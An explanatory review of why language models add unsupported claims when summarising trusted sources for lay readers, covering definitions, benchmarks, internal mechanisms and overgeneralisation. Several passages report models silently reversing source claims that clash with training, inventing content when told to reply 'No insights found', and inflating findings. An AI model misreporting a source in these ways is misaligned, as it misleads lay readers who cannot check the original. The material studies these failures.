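# Unsupported claims in language-model summaries of trusted sources for lay readers: causes, detection and reduction

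## What counts as a hallucination in a summary of a trusted source?

People use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to turn reliable but difficult texts into short summaries for readers without specialist training, known as lay or plain-language summaries. The original text, or source, may be a systematic review (a study that gathers and weighs all the trials on a medical question), the report of a single trial, official guidance or a news article. The summaries sometimes contain unsupported claims, which are statements that neither appear in the source nor follow from it. Much of the research on such claims uses the better-known but looser term "hallucination", which different groups define differently. The choice of definition can change a measured error rate almost fourfold, and in one comparison it determined whether human writers or models were judged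 the more careful summarisers.

### How a model writes a summary

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks a token, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The model learns to continue fluent language from these examples, but OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that none of them are labeled as true or false.

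When a model is given a question but no source text, it can answer only from what training stored in its numerical parameters, loosely called its memory. Researchers at OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for a colleague's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. For a summary, the user pastes in the source or the software fetches it, so every new token depends on the source as well as on training. Tying a model's output to supplied or retrieved text in this way is called grounding. It helps because the model can copy or rephrase the right material, but training still affects what it writes. The parameters that let a model turn "hypertension" into "high blood pressure" also hold whatever else it learned about hypertension, and ordinary text generation has no separate step that compares a finished sentence with the source.

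### An invented example

Take an invented trial. According to the source, drug A lowered systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) by 6 mmHg more than a placebo did, in 412 adults aged 60 to 75, over 12 weeks. The researchers did not measure strokes, and the source notes this. A model then produces a lay summary, also invented:

> Drug A lowers blood pressure in older people. It helps prevent strokes. High blood pressure strains the heart.

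Researchers usually begin by splitting a summary into atomic claims, single statements that a checker can assess separately. This summary splits easily because each sentence makes one claim, but real sentences are harder to split. For example, "Drug A safely lowers blood pressure" makes at least two claims, and a checker who doesn't separate out "safely" may accept the claim about side effects along with the one about blood pressure.

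| Claim | Against the source | Against what is true | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A lowers blood pressure in older people | Supported in part, but broader than the finding | Unknown beyond the people and period studied | Overgeneralisation |
| Drug A helps prevent strokes | Absent; nobody measured strokes | Unknown | Unsupported claim |
| High blood pressure strains the heart | Absent | True | Explanation claim |

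The blood-pressure sentence starts out as a simplification claim, one that restates something in the source in easier words, as a lay summary should. But it goes too far, because a reader of 85 would reasonably think it covers her, and the trial enrolled nobody over 75. This is an overgeneralisation, a conclusion broader than the source's, for example one that omits the group studied or the uncertainty. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a test set for software that detects hallucinations, distinguishes this error from unsupported detail. An overgeneralisation stays loosely connected to the source but changes its strength, scope or certainty.

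The stroke sentence is not a rewording of "6 mmHg", and this trial provides no direct evidence for or against it. The claim is plausible, since doctors lower blood pressure partly to prevent strokes, and a later trial might support it for drug A. In the sense most useful for summaries, a hallucination is a claim that is attributed to the source but that the source contradicts or does not support. The stroke sentence is also a hallucination in this sense, because the summary presents it as one of the trial's results.

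The sentence about the heart is an explanation claim: a definition, background fact or example that is not in the source but that the writer adds to help the reader. Any textbook would confirm it, and it may be the most useful sentence in the summary for someone who has never understood why blood pressure matters. Strictly, it is still an unsupported claim. Whether it is also a hallucination depends on whether a reader would mistake it for a finding of the trial, and the summary doesn't mark it as background.

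*PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) applied this distinction between simplification and explanation to human-written summaries. Annotators with degrees in biomedical sciences sorted 2,740 sentences from 200 plain-language summaries, mainly of systematic reviews published by the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane. They classed 44% of the sentences as explanations, and two thirds of those had no counterpart in the scientific abstract. The two-thirds figure overstates how much background came from outside the reviews, because the annotators compared each summary only with the abstract. Of the 1,213 "explanations", 512 reported methods or results, and many of these presumably came from the body of the review. The distinction is also not sharp, since the annotators' agreement on which sentences were explanations was only 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected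 by chance.

The drug A summary also has omissions, which are important points in the source that a summary leaves out. They include the size of the effect and the note about strokes. An omission is a separate fault from an unsupported claim, but it can make one harder to notice. If the summary had kept the note about strokes, the stroke sentence would have looked odd beside it.

A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, and factual if its claims are true, whether or not they appear in the source. The heart sentence is factual but unfaithful. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer example. If a passage states that water has a smell, a summary stating that water is odourless is a hallucination, even though it is true. A summary that repeated the passage's mistake would be faithful but false.

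Researchers often use software to compare a summary with its source. An entailment model classifies whether a text supports, contradicts or is neutral towards a statement. Given only the drug A source, it should label both the stroke sentence and the heart sentence "neutral", so its labels cannot distinguish the risky addition from the helpful one. A model judge is a language model instructed to grade a text, here by checking its claims against a source. Those instructions strongly affect what it marks as an error.

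### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

Many papers still use an older division from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which sorts hallucinations by where their material comes from. Intrinsic hallucinations misuse material from the source, while extrinsic ones add material that is not in it. One of the paper's examples is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won his party's nomination for mayor of London and whose main rival was likely to be Sadiq Khan. One system wrote of "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This error is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office but does not say Khan had held it. Another system wrote "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic error because "Nigel" does not come from the article. The paper does not count paraphrases, or anything a reader could infer from the document,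 as hallucinations.

Later writers defined the terms more strictly. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the version that became standard, in which an intrinsic hallucination directly contradicts the source and an extrinsic one cannot be verified from it. This version usually agrees with the 2020 wording, but arguably not on the stroke sentence. The drug A source mentions strokes, so by the 2020 wording the summary misuses source material and the error is intrinsic. By the later wording the error is extrinsic, because an unmeasured effect may still exist and the sentence therefore contradicts nothing in the source. Anyone comparing counts of "intrinsic" errors across papers needs to know which version each paper used.

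Maynez and colleagues also found that a source-only count flags journalists' summaries about as often as machine-written ones. They took 500 BBC articles and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, four from the summarising systems of the day and one from the journalist. Three annotators marked any words in each summary that the article did not support. Between 73% and 79% of the systems' summaries contained a hallucination that all three had marked, compared with 76.9% of the journalists' summaries.

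About three quarters of the BBC journalists' opening sentences counted as hallucinated when checked only against the rest of the article, but journalists do not make errors that often. The dataset used these sentences as its summaries, and journalists put facts there that they do not repeat further down. When annotators checked the systems' hallucinated summaries against Wikipedia and web searches, they found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations (additions not found in the article) were erroneous. The journalists' sentences were left out of this second check because they were presumed to be factual. The source-only count therefore gave similar scores to additions that were nearly always wrong and additions that were probably nearly always right. The systems are long obsolete, but source-only counts still have this problem.

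### Is a true addition an error?

Maynez and colleagues reported that their field had no consensus on whether a summary may contain true information from outside the document. They accepted such additions if they make a better summary and are factual given the document and background knowledge. The disagreement has continued with newer models. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* illustrates it with a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might call it correct. The paper proposes that every test should specify what it treats as the truth and which source takes precedence when two conflict. OpenAI, for instance, defines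 hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", and by that definition the heart sentence could never be one.

There are good reasons to judge a summary by its source alone. A reader who wants to know what a Cochrane review found has chosen the review as the authority. The checker has only one fixed document to read, whereas checking for truth requires someone to settle what is true about blood pressure or any other topic the model brings up. Additions from a model's memory can also be outdated. *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* (2023), a study of news summarisation, sorted additions into factual, outdated and non-verifiable ones, counting as outdated those that matched past knowledge. A screening age or recommended dose added from memory could easily be outdated too.

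The drawback of the source-only standard is that it gives the heart sentence and the stroke sentence the same mark. Bao and colleagues tried to avoid this with graded labels: "benign" for a clear addition that knowledge or common sense supports and that a reader would accept, "unwanted" for contradictions and baseless additions, and "questionable" for cases where the answer depends on who is judging. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, ranked fourth of ten when only unwanted hallucinations were counted, but tied for seventh when benign and questionable ones were included. The 660 summaries came from a set that the researchers had chosen because detection software disagreed about them, so the ranking may not hold for ordinary text. The annotators also agreed much less about the two intermediate labels than about the clear cases.

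*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative evidence on lay summaries. It compares human summaries with those of five leading models from spring 2026 on five collections of documents: Chinese web novels, news stories, conference talks, European Union laws, and research papers paired with news articles for a general audience. Four automatic checkers split each summary into atomic claims and scored how well the evidence supported them. In the main test, the checkers used both the source and web search results as evidence, and human summaries scored higher on average. The researchers then repeated the test without web search.

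When summaries were checked against the source alone, little changed on four of the collections, and the human writers stayed ahead by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the lay science articles, all five models beat the human writers, scoring between 0.724 and 0.752 against 0.689. With the web evidence restored, the human score rose to about its level on the other collections. The lay collection was also the only one whose prompt invited the models to explain technical terms; the other four prompts forbade adding information. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the source-only check had mainly penalised legitimate background.

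That reading is plausible, but web search is a lenient test. News articles about research are usually online, so a search could return the article under test, or the press release behind it, as evidence for the article's own claims. The recovery therefore shows only that the human additions have support somewhere on the web, not that they are true. The same study's guidelines for rating "faithfulness" also let people accept widely known facts that they could confirm elsewhere, so the rating mixes faithfulness with factuality.

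### How far may a summary infer?

Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, argue against literal checking for another kind of document, the structured note that a model drafts from a conversation between doctor and patient. They generated notes from 100 anonymised transcripts and graded them with two versions of a model judge. The first was told to mark as hallucinated anything not directly stated in the conversation, and it reported a mean hallucination rate of 35.2%. The second accepted paraphrases and any inference that a trained clinician would reasonably draw, and it could look up terms in medical reference sources. It reported a rate of 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found. The researchers conclude that most of the errors flagged by the literal judge were artefacts of the grading.

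Much of that gap is a problem with the literal judge rather than with source-only checking. The judge rejected "emesis" because the patient had talked about vomiting, and "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name, Zestril. Maynez and colleagues would have accepted "emesis" as a paraphrase, and a checker with a drug dictionary would have accepted "lisinopril". The real disagreement is over diagnoses. In the sample conversation, the doctor stops the patient's ibuprofen and orders a test for a bacterium that causes ulcers. The second judge allowed "peptic ulcer disease" in the note, although the doctor never uses those words.

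The evidence for the lenient judge is weaker than the matching averages make it look, because two graders can reach similar rates while flagging different claims. The paper's sample note also describes a 54-year-old with a smoking history of 15 pack-years (a pack-year is a packet a day for a year). The printed transcript gives no age, and the patient says only that they smoked for about fifteen years. The age may have come from the patient's chart, but the packet a day looks like a guess.

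The lenient rule probably should not apply to lay summaries. A clinician who reads "peptic ulcer disease" in a note can recognise a working diagnosis and overrule it, but a lay reader usually cannot. Under that rule, the sentence about drug A and strokes would probably pass, since a trained clinician might well infer that a drug that lowers blood pressure helps to prevent strokes. The source does not include that claim, and it states that nobody measured strokes. A safer rule for lay readers would accept only what follows from the source and count anything merely likely given the source as an addition. Some cases will still be unclear, and *SHAM-Bench* has a category for supposed hallucinations that may be acceptable paraphrase or modest inference.

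A checker can use both standards by recording whether a claim is in the source and, if it is not, whether it is true. The heart sentence would be recorded as absent and true, and the stroke sentence as absent and untested. Combining these answers into a single "hallucination rate" loses the information an editor would most want. Some software now checks whether explanatory claims are true by looking them up in outside references.

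### What a verified source does not guarantee

Suppose a panel of experts has confirmed every sentence in the drug A report. A model that summarises the report writes new sentences, which the panel has not checked. Whether these match the report depends on the model, so the quality of the source does not guarantee that the summary is faithful or factual. An explanation claim adds information from outside the report, which the panel did not check, and an overgeneralisation extends a confirmed finding to people and periods for which nobody confirmed it.

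A faithful summary can still misinform readers. A source that was sound when experts checked it may be out of date a year later, and a faithful summary will repeat the outdated statement. A summary can also mislead by omission even if all its claims are supported, for instance by reporting a drug's benefit but not its side effects. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* notes that a model might improve on tests of faithfulness while getting worse on tests of factual accuracy, because the tests measure different things.

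Readers with the time and training to read a verified source can check a summary against its fixed text. Most lay readers lack the time or the training, which is why they wanted a summary. Someone who sees a respected journal's name above the drug A summary has as much reason to believe the sentence about strokes as the one about blood pressure.

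## Why does a model add claims when the source is in front of it?

Supplying a source changes how likely each next word is, but what the model learned in training still affects its output. Most explanations of unsupported claims begin with this fact, though some have been tested much better than others. The stronger evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed one thing, such as a claim in the source or a component of the model, and measured the effect on the output. Correlations, such as a higher error rate for longer articles, are weaker evidence because the errors could have another cause.

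### When the source and training pull apart

The probabilities in this table are invented, but they show how the drug A summary could have acquired its sentence about strokes.

| Summary so far | Possible next word | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A lowers blood pressure by | 6 | 3% | 95% |
| Drug A lowers blood pressure by | 10 | 30% | 1% |
| Drug A helps to | lower | 35% | 70% |
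| Drug A helps to | prevent | 40% | 20% |
| Drug A helps to prevent | strokes | 45% | 55% |

Where the source gives a figure, the model assigns nearly all the probability to that figure. After "helps to", the most likely word given the source is "lower", but the model still assigns some probability to "prevent" because so much text about blood-pressure drugs continues that way. If the software picks words in proportion to these probabilities, one summary in five will use "prevent". The source doesn't mention anything that the drug prevents, so the model has to choose the next word largely from patterns it learned in training. The source may even make "strokes" more likely, because the word appears in the note that nobody measured strokes. Some methods of choosing words use the difference between the last two columns.

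How often a model follows a source over its memory depends partly on how the source is written. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments on question answering. In one, researchers swapped a name in a passage, and models still gave the remembered answer 47% of the time. In the other, researchers supplied fluent passages that contradicted the models' memory, and models followed the passage 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. Trusted sources are usually fluent and coherent, which is reassuring, but both experiments tested short answers to questions, so the results may not apply to summaries.

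In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on summaries. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents in the style of institutional reports. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, so any difference between the summaries had to come from that claim. The claim agreed with what models learn in training in one version and contradicted it in the other. Every model summarized the contradicting version less faithfully. The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points and was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some models refused the task or hedged, while others reversed the claim without any sign of the change. The gap nearly disappeared on political and historical questions, where training had left the models with no firm answer.

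Zahraei and colleagues distinguish this from hallucination because the model alters something in the source instead of inventing something new. But a summary that reverses a finding still misreports the source. A more serious objection to applying this result to trusted sources is that the documents contradicting the model's training made false or harmful claims, which systematic reviews seldom do. With a trusted source, the danger would be that the model alters a true but surprising finding, such as a trial result that overturns standard advice. There is some evidence of this too. When the prompt asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason before summarising, it faithfully reported only 42.4% of the documents whose claims *agreed* with its training, and it often recast a document as parody or a thought experiment. The researchers attribute this to the model treating correct but counterintuitive claims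 as suspect.

The stroke sentence differs slightly, because the drug A source leaves open whether the drug has that effect. If training can override an explicit statement, it can presumably fill a gap in the source more easily, but these experiments did not test that.

### Components that copy and components that recall

Other researchers have looked for the two influences inside the model. A language model is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention heads carry information from earlier text to the word the model is writing. The feed-forward block then transforms the result, and many researchers think these blocks are the main store of facts from training.

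Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked models to retrieve it. One sentence said that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. For each attention head, the researchers counted how often it attended most to the word the model was copying. Only about 3% to 6% of heads did this for at least a tenth of the words, and the researchers named them retrieval heads. When they switched off the top 50, every model's score on the test fell below 50 out of 100, while switching off 50 random heads lowered scores far less. The damaged models still wrote fluently, but one gave a plausible answer from memory, a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge, instead of the answer in the text.

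This intervention shows that models need these heads to copy from a text, but not why a model with all its heads intact makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that in such cases the retrieval heads had mostly been attending to the first word of the input, but this is a correlation and may not be what caused the mistakes.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied ordinary errors in Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, using responses that people had checked against supplied documents. The tasks included news summaries. The researchers calculated two scores:

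- The context score compares the parts of the source that a head attended to with the word that the model then wrote. For 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, it was lower on average in hallucinated responses.
- The knowledge score measures how far a feed-forward block shifts the probabilities of the next word. In the later layers, it was higher in hallucinated responses.

They then added noise to the heads that copy and amplified the feed-forward blocks most associated with hallucination. Both changes altered the probability of truthful responses more than the same changes to other components did. This links the components to truthful output, but the researchers did not count whether the altered model hallucinated more. They came closer to testing that in a reverse experiment, where software strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward blocks whenever the two scores indicated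 likely hallucination. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found the resulting answers somewhat more truthful. The scores are also far from a full explanation of hallucination. Given one hallucinated and one truthful response from the main dataset, they rank the pair correctly about three quarters of the time, compared with half for random guessing.

Heads that favour the context and heads that favour memory can change roles, so an engineer can't simply turn one group up or down. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work in which the two groups swapped roles after a slight change in how much the context and memory conflicted. Retrieval heads have still proved useful in training. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) presents a method that collects answers from a model with and without its retrieval heads, trains the model on the contrast between them, and improves its handling of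 long texts.

Zahraei and colleagues tested the most direct intervention on summaries, using Gemma 3 27B. The model's internal activity that separated contradicting documents from agreeing ones lay almost entirely along one direction. Removing the activity along that direction restored a faithful summary in 11 of 12 failed cases. The study used only 30 documents, and its result concerns claims that a model overrides. Models may add claims through a different process.

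### What the training examples teach

Developers train a model on human summaries by showing it a document and raising the probability of each word in the human's summary, whether or not the document supports it. Suppose a summary of a drug trial includes "High blood pressure strains the heart," but the trial report doesn't. The writer knew the fact or looked it up, but nothing in the training example shows this. The model learns only that a sentence of this kind belongs in a summary, and when it summarizes a report on another drug, it will produce a similar sentence from memory.

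The BBC dataset described earlier fits this account, because systems trained on the journalists' sentences added outside material about as often as the journalists did. This evidence is only suggestive, since weak systems might have invented material anyway. A proper test would train the same model twice, once on sentences that include the outside facts and once on sentences without them. The mechanism matters for lay summaries because the people who write them also add a good deal of background.

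Better evidence that examples matter comes from direct preference optimisation, a later stage of training in which developers show a model pairs of answers and mark one as better. Zahraei and colleagues followed one open model, Tulu 3 70B, through this stage. On documents with unsafe or socially sensitive claims, the share of its summaries that were faithful fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, while silent reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. The researchers repeated the stage on a smaller model, with the pairs rebuilt so that the faithful summary of a contradicting source was always marked as better. The gap between agreeing and contradicting sources halved, from 21.6 to 10.7 points. So the examples were a cause, though evidently not the only one.

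### Does grading reward invention?

OpenAI's paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* offers a more general theory, which its researchers have since published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Its first step is to show that writing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Any model can serve as a crude sorter of statements, if one treats those above a certain probability as valid and the rest as errors. In simplified form, the paper proves that

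writing error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − miscalibration.

Miscalibration here is a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies, and it tends to be small after the first stage of training. The middle term is also small for birthdays, because each person has 364 wrong dates. A model can't work out a birthday from a pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

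Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know an answer. But nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper reviews give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If a wrong answer lost nine points instead, a guess would score better on average than "I don't know" only when the model was more than 90% confident.

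The part about rare facts applies poorly to summarising, because a summariser doesn't need to remember how far drug A lowered blood pressure when the page gives the number. OpenAI's researchers say their analysis also covers systems that retrieve documents, and they give an example of an error about text in the prompt: asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", a model repeatedly answered 2 or 3. But they attribute that error to the model being poorly suited to counting letters, rather than to a rare fact. For summaries, the inequality would concern failures to tell supported sentences from unsupported ones, and the theory does not predict how common those failures are. It also assumes that the training examples contain no errors, which would be false if human-written summaries included facts from outside the source.

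The argument about grading applies to summaries in some situations. Unlike someone facing an exam question, a summariser can usually leave strokes out and lose nothing. The pressure to guess returns when the summariser is asked for something the source lacks, such as when a template has a heading for side effects but the trial report never mentions any.

*From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking five models to summarise what a set of documents said about a subtopic that none of the documents discussed. The models were told to reply "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-4o wrote a summary anyway up to 44% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 79%. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), a larger test on question answering, asked 35 open-weight models for details that the supplied documents did not contain. The best model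 invented an answer 1.19% of the time, and other strong models 5% to 7%. Some models that were good at finding facts were still prone to inventing missing ones. The theory predicts this behaviour, but neither study varied how developers had graded the models, so the role of grading remains an inference.

### Long sources and several sources

Roig's figures are for documents totalling about 32,000 tokens, which is longer than most trial reports. At 128,000 tokens the rate of invention nearly tripled, and at 200,000 it exceeded 10% for all 11 models that could accept that much text. Roig, who works for an AI company, generated the documents from a database, and so knew the correct answers and could control the length. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, also found more hallucinations in summaries of longer articles, but those articles also differed in other ways.

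The position of information in a source also affects how faithfully a model summarises it. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, found that models summarised the beginning and end of long inputs more faithfully than the middle. When they reordered the inputs, faithfulness dropped if the most important documents were in the middle, which is good evidence that position itself was a cause. Newer models vary in how well they handle long texts. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on inferences fell to nearly 50% for facts in the middle of the text, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 remained stable as the text grew longer.

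The number of documents may matter less than their total length. When Belem and colleagues increased the number of documents from two to ten, the share of hallucinated points changed by no more than about five percentage points for most models, though the summaries missed more of the relevant material. Errors were more common towards the end of the summaries. The study's hallucination rates, which reach 75%, include off-topic and redundant points as well as unsupported claims.

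Wan and colleagues found that summarising a long source in pieces and merging the results made summaries less faithful to the source. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) gives an example that suggests why. A cooking guide advised cutting vegetables into pieces two to three inches long for cooking, but allowed longer pieces for eating raw. The merged summary gave two to three inches for all of them. A drug summary could lose the phrase "in adults aged 60 to 75" in the same way.

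### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In Vectara's ranking, several of these, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, hallucinated in more than 10% of summaries, compared with 3.3% for the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The models differ in many other ways, so the ranking cannot show that reasoning causes the higher rates.

Yuan and Zhang varied how much the models reasoned. Across eight datasets, GPT-5 scored higher for faithfulness than GPT-4.1 with any of eight prompting strategies, and people who judged a sample of the summaries also rated GPT-5 highest. But GPT-5's scores fell when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from minimal to high. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no clear trend. When it summarized scientific papers, going from no reasoning to the largest reasoning budget lowered one automatic faithfulness score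 from 0.88 to 0.75 and raised another from 0.48 to 0.53, so part of the apparent effect of reasoning may come from the scoring tools.

When a source conflicts with what a model learned in training, asking the model to reason first has mixed effects. Zahraei and colleagues report that reasoning widened the gap between Llama 3.1 70B's results on documents that agreed with its training and those that contradicted it, from 26.1 to 40.7 points. However, reasoning seems to have helped on 328 real posts containing health misinformation. The seven models' rates of unfaithful summaries ranged from 37% to 46% without it and from 17% to 42% with it. The reasoning is also not a reliable record of the source. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that small reasoning models made more unsupported statements in their intermediate steps than in their final answers.

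*HalluWorld* (2026) may explain some of these mixed results. It found that extended reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.6's errors from 3.7% to 1.7% on facts the model could read directly from the supplied text, but raised them from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about cause and effect, where the model had to work out what would happen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. The researchers suspect that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate steps. A model can read the fall of 6 mmHg directly from the drug A report, but going from lower blood pressure to fewer strokes requires an inference about cause and effect.

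## Why does writing for non-experts raise the risk?

A lay summary has to replace or explain many of the technical terms, figures and caveats that a summary for specialists could keep, so the model writes more text that has no matching phrase in the source. Each kind of change can introduce its own kind of error. There is good evidence that models broaden scientific findings when they summarise them, and some evidence that tailoring a summary to one person makes it less faithful. It is much less clear whether asking for a lay summary makes errors more common than asking for any other summary. Nearly all the evidence comes from health and medicine.

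### Replacing technical terms

Twelve teams entered the PLABA competition in 2023 and 2024, and most built systems to rewrite medical abstracts for the public. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track*, by the organisers Ondov, Xia and colleagues (2025), also identifies five methods that human writers use to deal with difficult terms, of which there were about 26 in each abstract. The examples in this table come from that paper, but the errors are invented.

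| Method | Example | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute an everyday word | "Myocardial infarction" becomes "heart attack" | "Remission" becomes "cure" |
| Explain the term | "Duodenum" stays, with a definition | The definition is wrong |
| Use a broader term | "Nucleic acid amplification test" becomes "lab test" | "ACE inhibitors" becomes "blood-pressure drugs", so a finding about one class seems to cover them all |
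| Add an example | "Such as Parkinson's" follows "neurodegenerative diseases" | The trial enrolled nobody with Parkinson's |
| Omit the term | The writer rephrases the sentence to avoid it | "6 mmHg more than a placebo" becomes "6 mmHg" |

The last error changes the result, even though every word left in the sentence comes from the source. Suppose that blood pressure fell by 4 mmHg in the placebo group and by 10 mmHg in the drug A group. The trial's finding is the difference, 6 mmHg. If the summary leaves out the placebo, 6 mmHg reads as the total fall that a patient on drug A can expect.

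A near-synonym can be just as hard to spot, because the new sentence reads naturally. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) give an example in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. Researchers had tested a vein procedure on people with dangerously poor blood flow to a limb, and concluded that it "was safe and could be performed successfully". In DeepSeek's summary, this became "a safe and effective treatment option". "Effective" is a stronger claim, because a surgeon can complete a procedure successfully without helping the patient.

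In the 2024 round of PLABA, human raters judged this step on its own, scoring the replacements and explanations that five entries had produced for difficult terms. The entries' average accuracy ranged from 81 to 96 out of 100. The organisers converted these scores from a three-point scale, so a score of 96 doesn't mean that 4% of the replacements were wrong.

### Turning numbers into words

The source on drug A reports that blood pressure fell by 6 mmHg more than with a placebo. Few lay readers know whether that is a lot, so a writer may use "slightly" or "substantially" instead of the number. Neither word follows from the number alone, because each requires a judgement about the size of the effect. If the source doesn't make that judgement, it comes from the model, and "substantially" is then an unsupported claim even if most cardiologists would agree with it.

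In a trial report, "significantly" usually means that chance alone would be unlikely to produce a difference as large as the one observed, whether or not that difference matters to patients. Lay readers may take the word in its everyday sense of "by a lot", so a model can give them a different claim even when it copies the source's wording.

Models also add the word "significantly" themselves. One abstract in Peters and Chin-Yee's collection reported that, among women who had had diabetes during pregnancy, the risk of type 2 diabetes was "incrementally lower" the more modifiable factors a woman had at an optimal level. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". This makes a gradual association sound like a large effect and presents a correlation as a cause. It also describes the factors as choices, which modifiable factors need not be.

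Researchers do not seem to have measured this step separately, so nobody knows how much it contributes to the overall error rate.

### Dropping qualifiers

Scientific conclusions usually come with limits, such as who took part, what dose they received and for how long. These limits make sentences long, so they are an obvious thing to cut. One abstract in the same study concluded that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo at two weekly doses over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B mentioned young people but left out the doses, the period and the placebo, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

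Peters and Chin-Yee measured how often this kind of thing happens. They collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models, covering 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading medical and general science journals. They then coded whether the conclusions in each source and each summary contained any of three kinds of generalisation:

- A *generic* describes a whole category without saying how many of its members the finding covers, as in "parental warmth is protective".
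- A *present-tense* generalisation states a result as something that holds now, where a more cautious text would report what happened in the study.
- An *action-guiding* generalisation recommends something, for example that doctors should offer a treatment.

If a summary contained one of these and its source contained none, the researchers counted an overgeneralisation. They did not check whether the broader claim was true.

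For the full articles, they also compared the models' summaries with expert summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest of new medical research. The experts' summaries were not detectably more general than the articles, but those by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were. The odds that a summary was more general than its article were 4.85 times as high for these models as for the experts.

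The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference. The odds are the probability that a summary contains a generalised conclusion divided by the probability that it doesn't, and they grow much faster than the probability when the outcome is common. If 20% of the experts' summaries had contained such a conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries did, which is a much larger share but less than three times the experts'.

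The table shows how many of each model's summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. The number varied widely between models. Only 20 of the abstracts themselves contained one.

| Model | Simple request | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
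| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |

Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across all the models, and raised them for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they did not test this. The odds were also 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each word.

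Why models do this is uncertain. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that the people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) raises another possibility, that models overestimate the credibility of generics, since they rated them more highly than lay people or experts did.

### Is the present tense an error?

Some of what Peters and Chin-Yee counted may be ordinary good writing. *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch's critique of the study, points out that abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a scientific paper, and that researchers generalise much more freely in their discussion sections. Readers also expect a summary to make some sense of the findings. On this view, the study shows that models loosen the wording of their sources, but it can't show whether the looser wording is exaggeration or reasonable inference.

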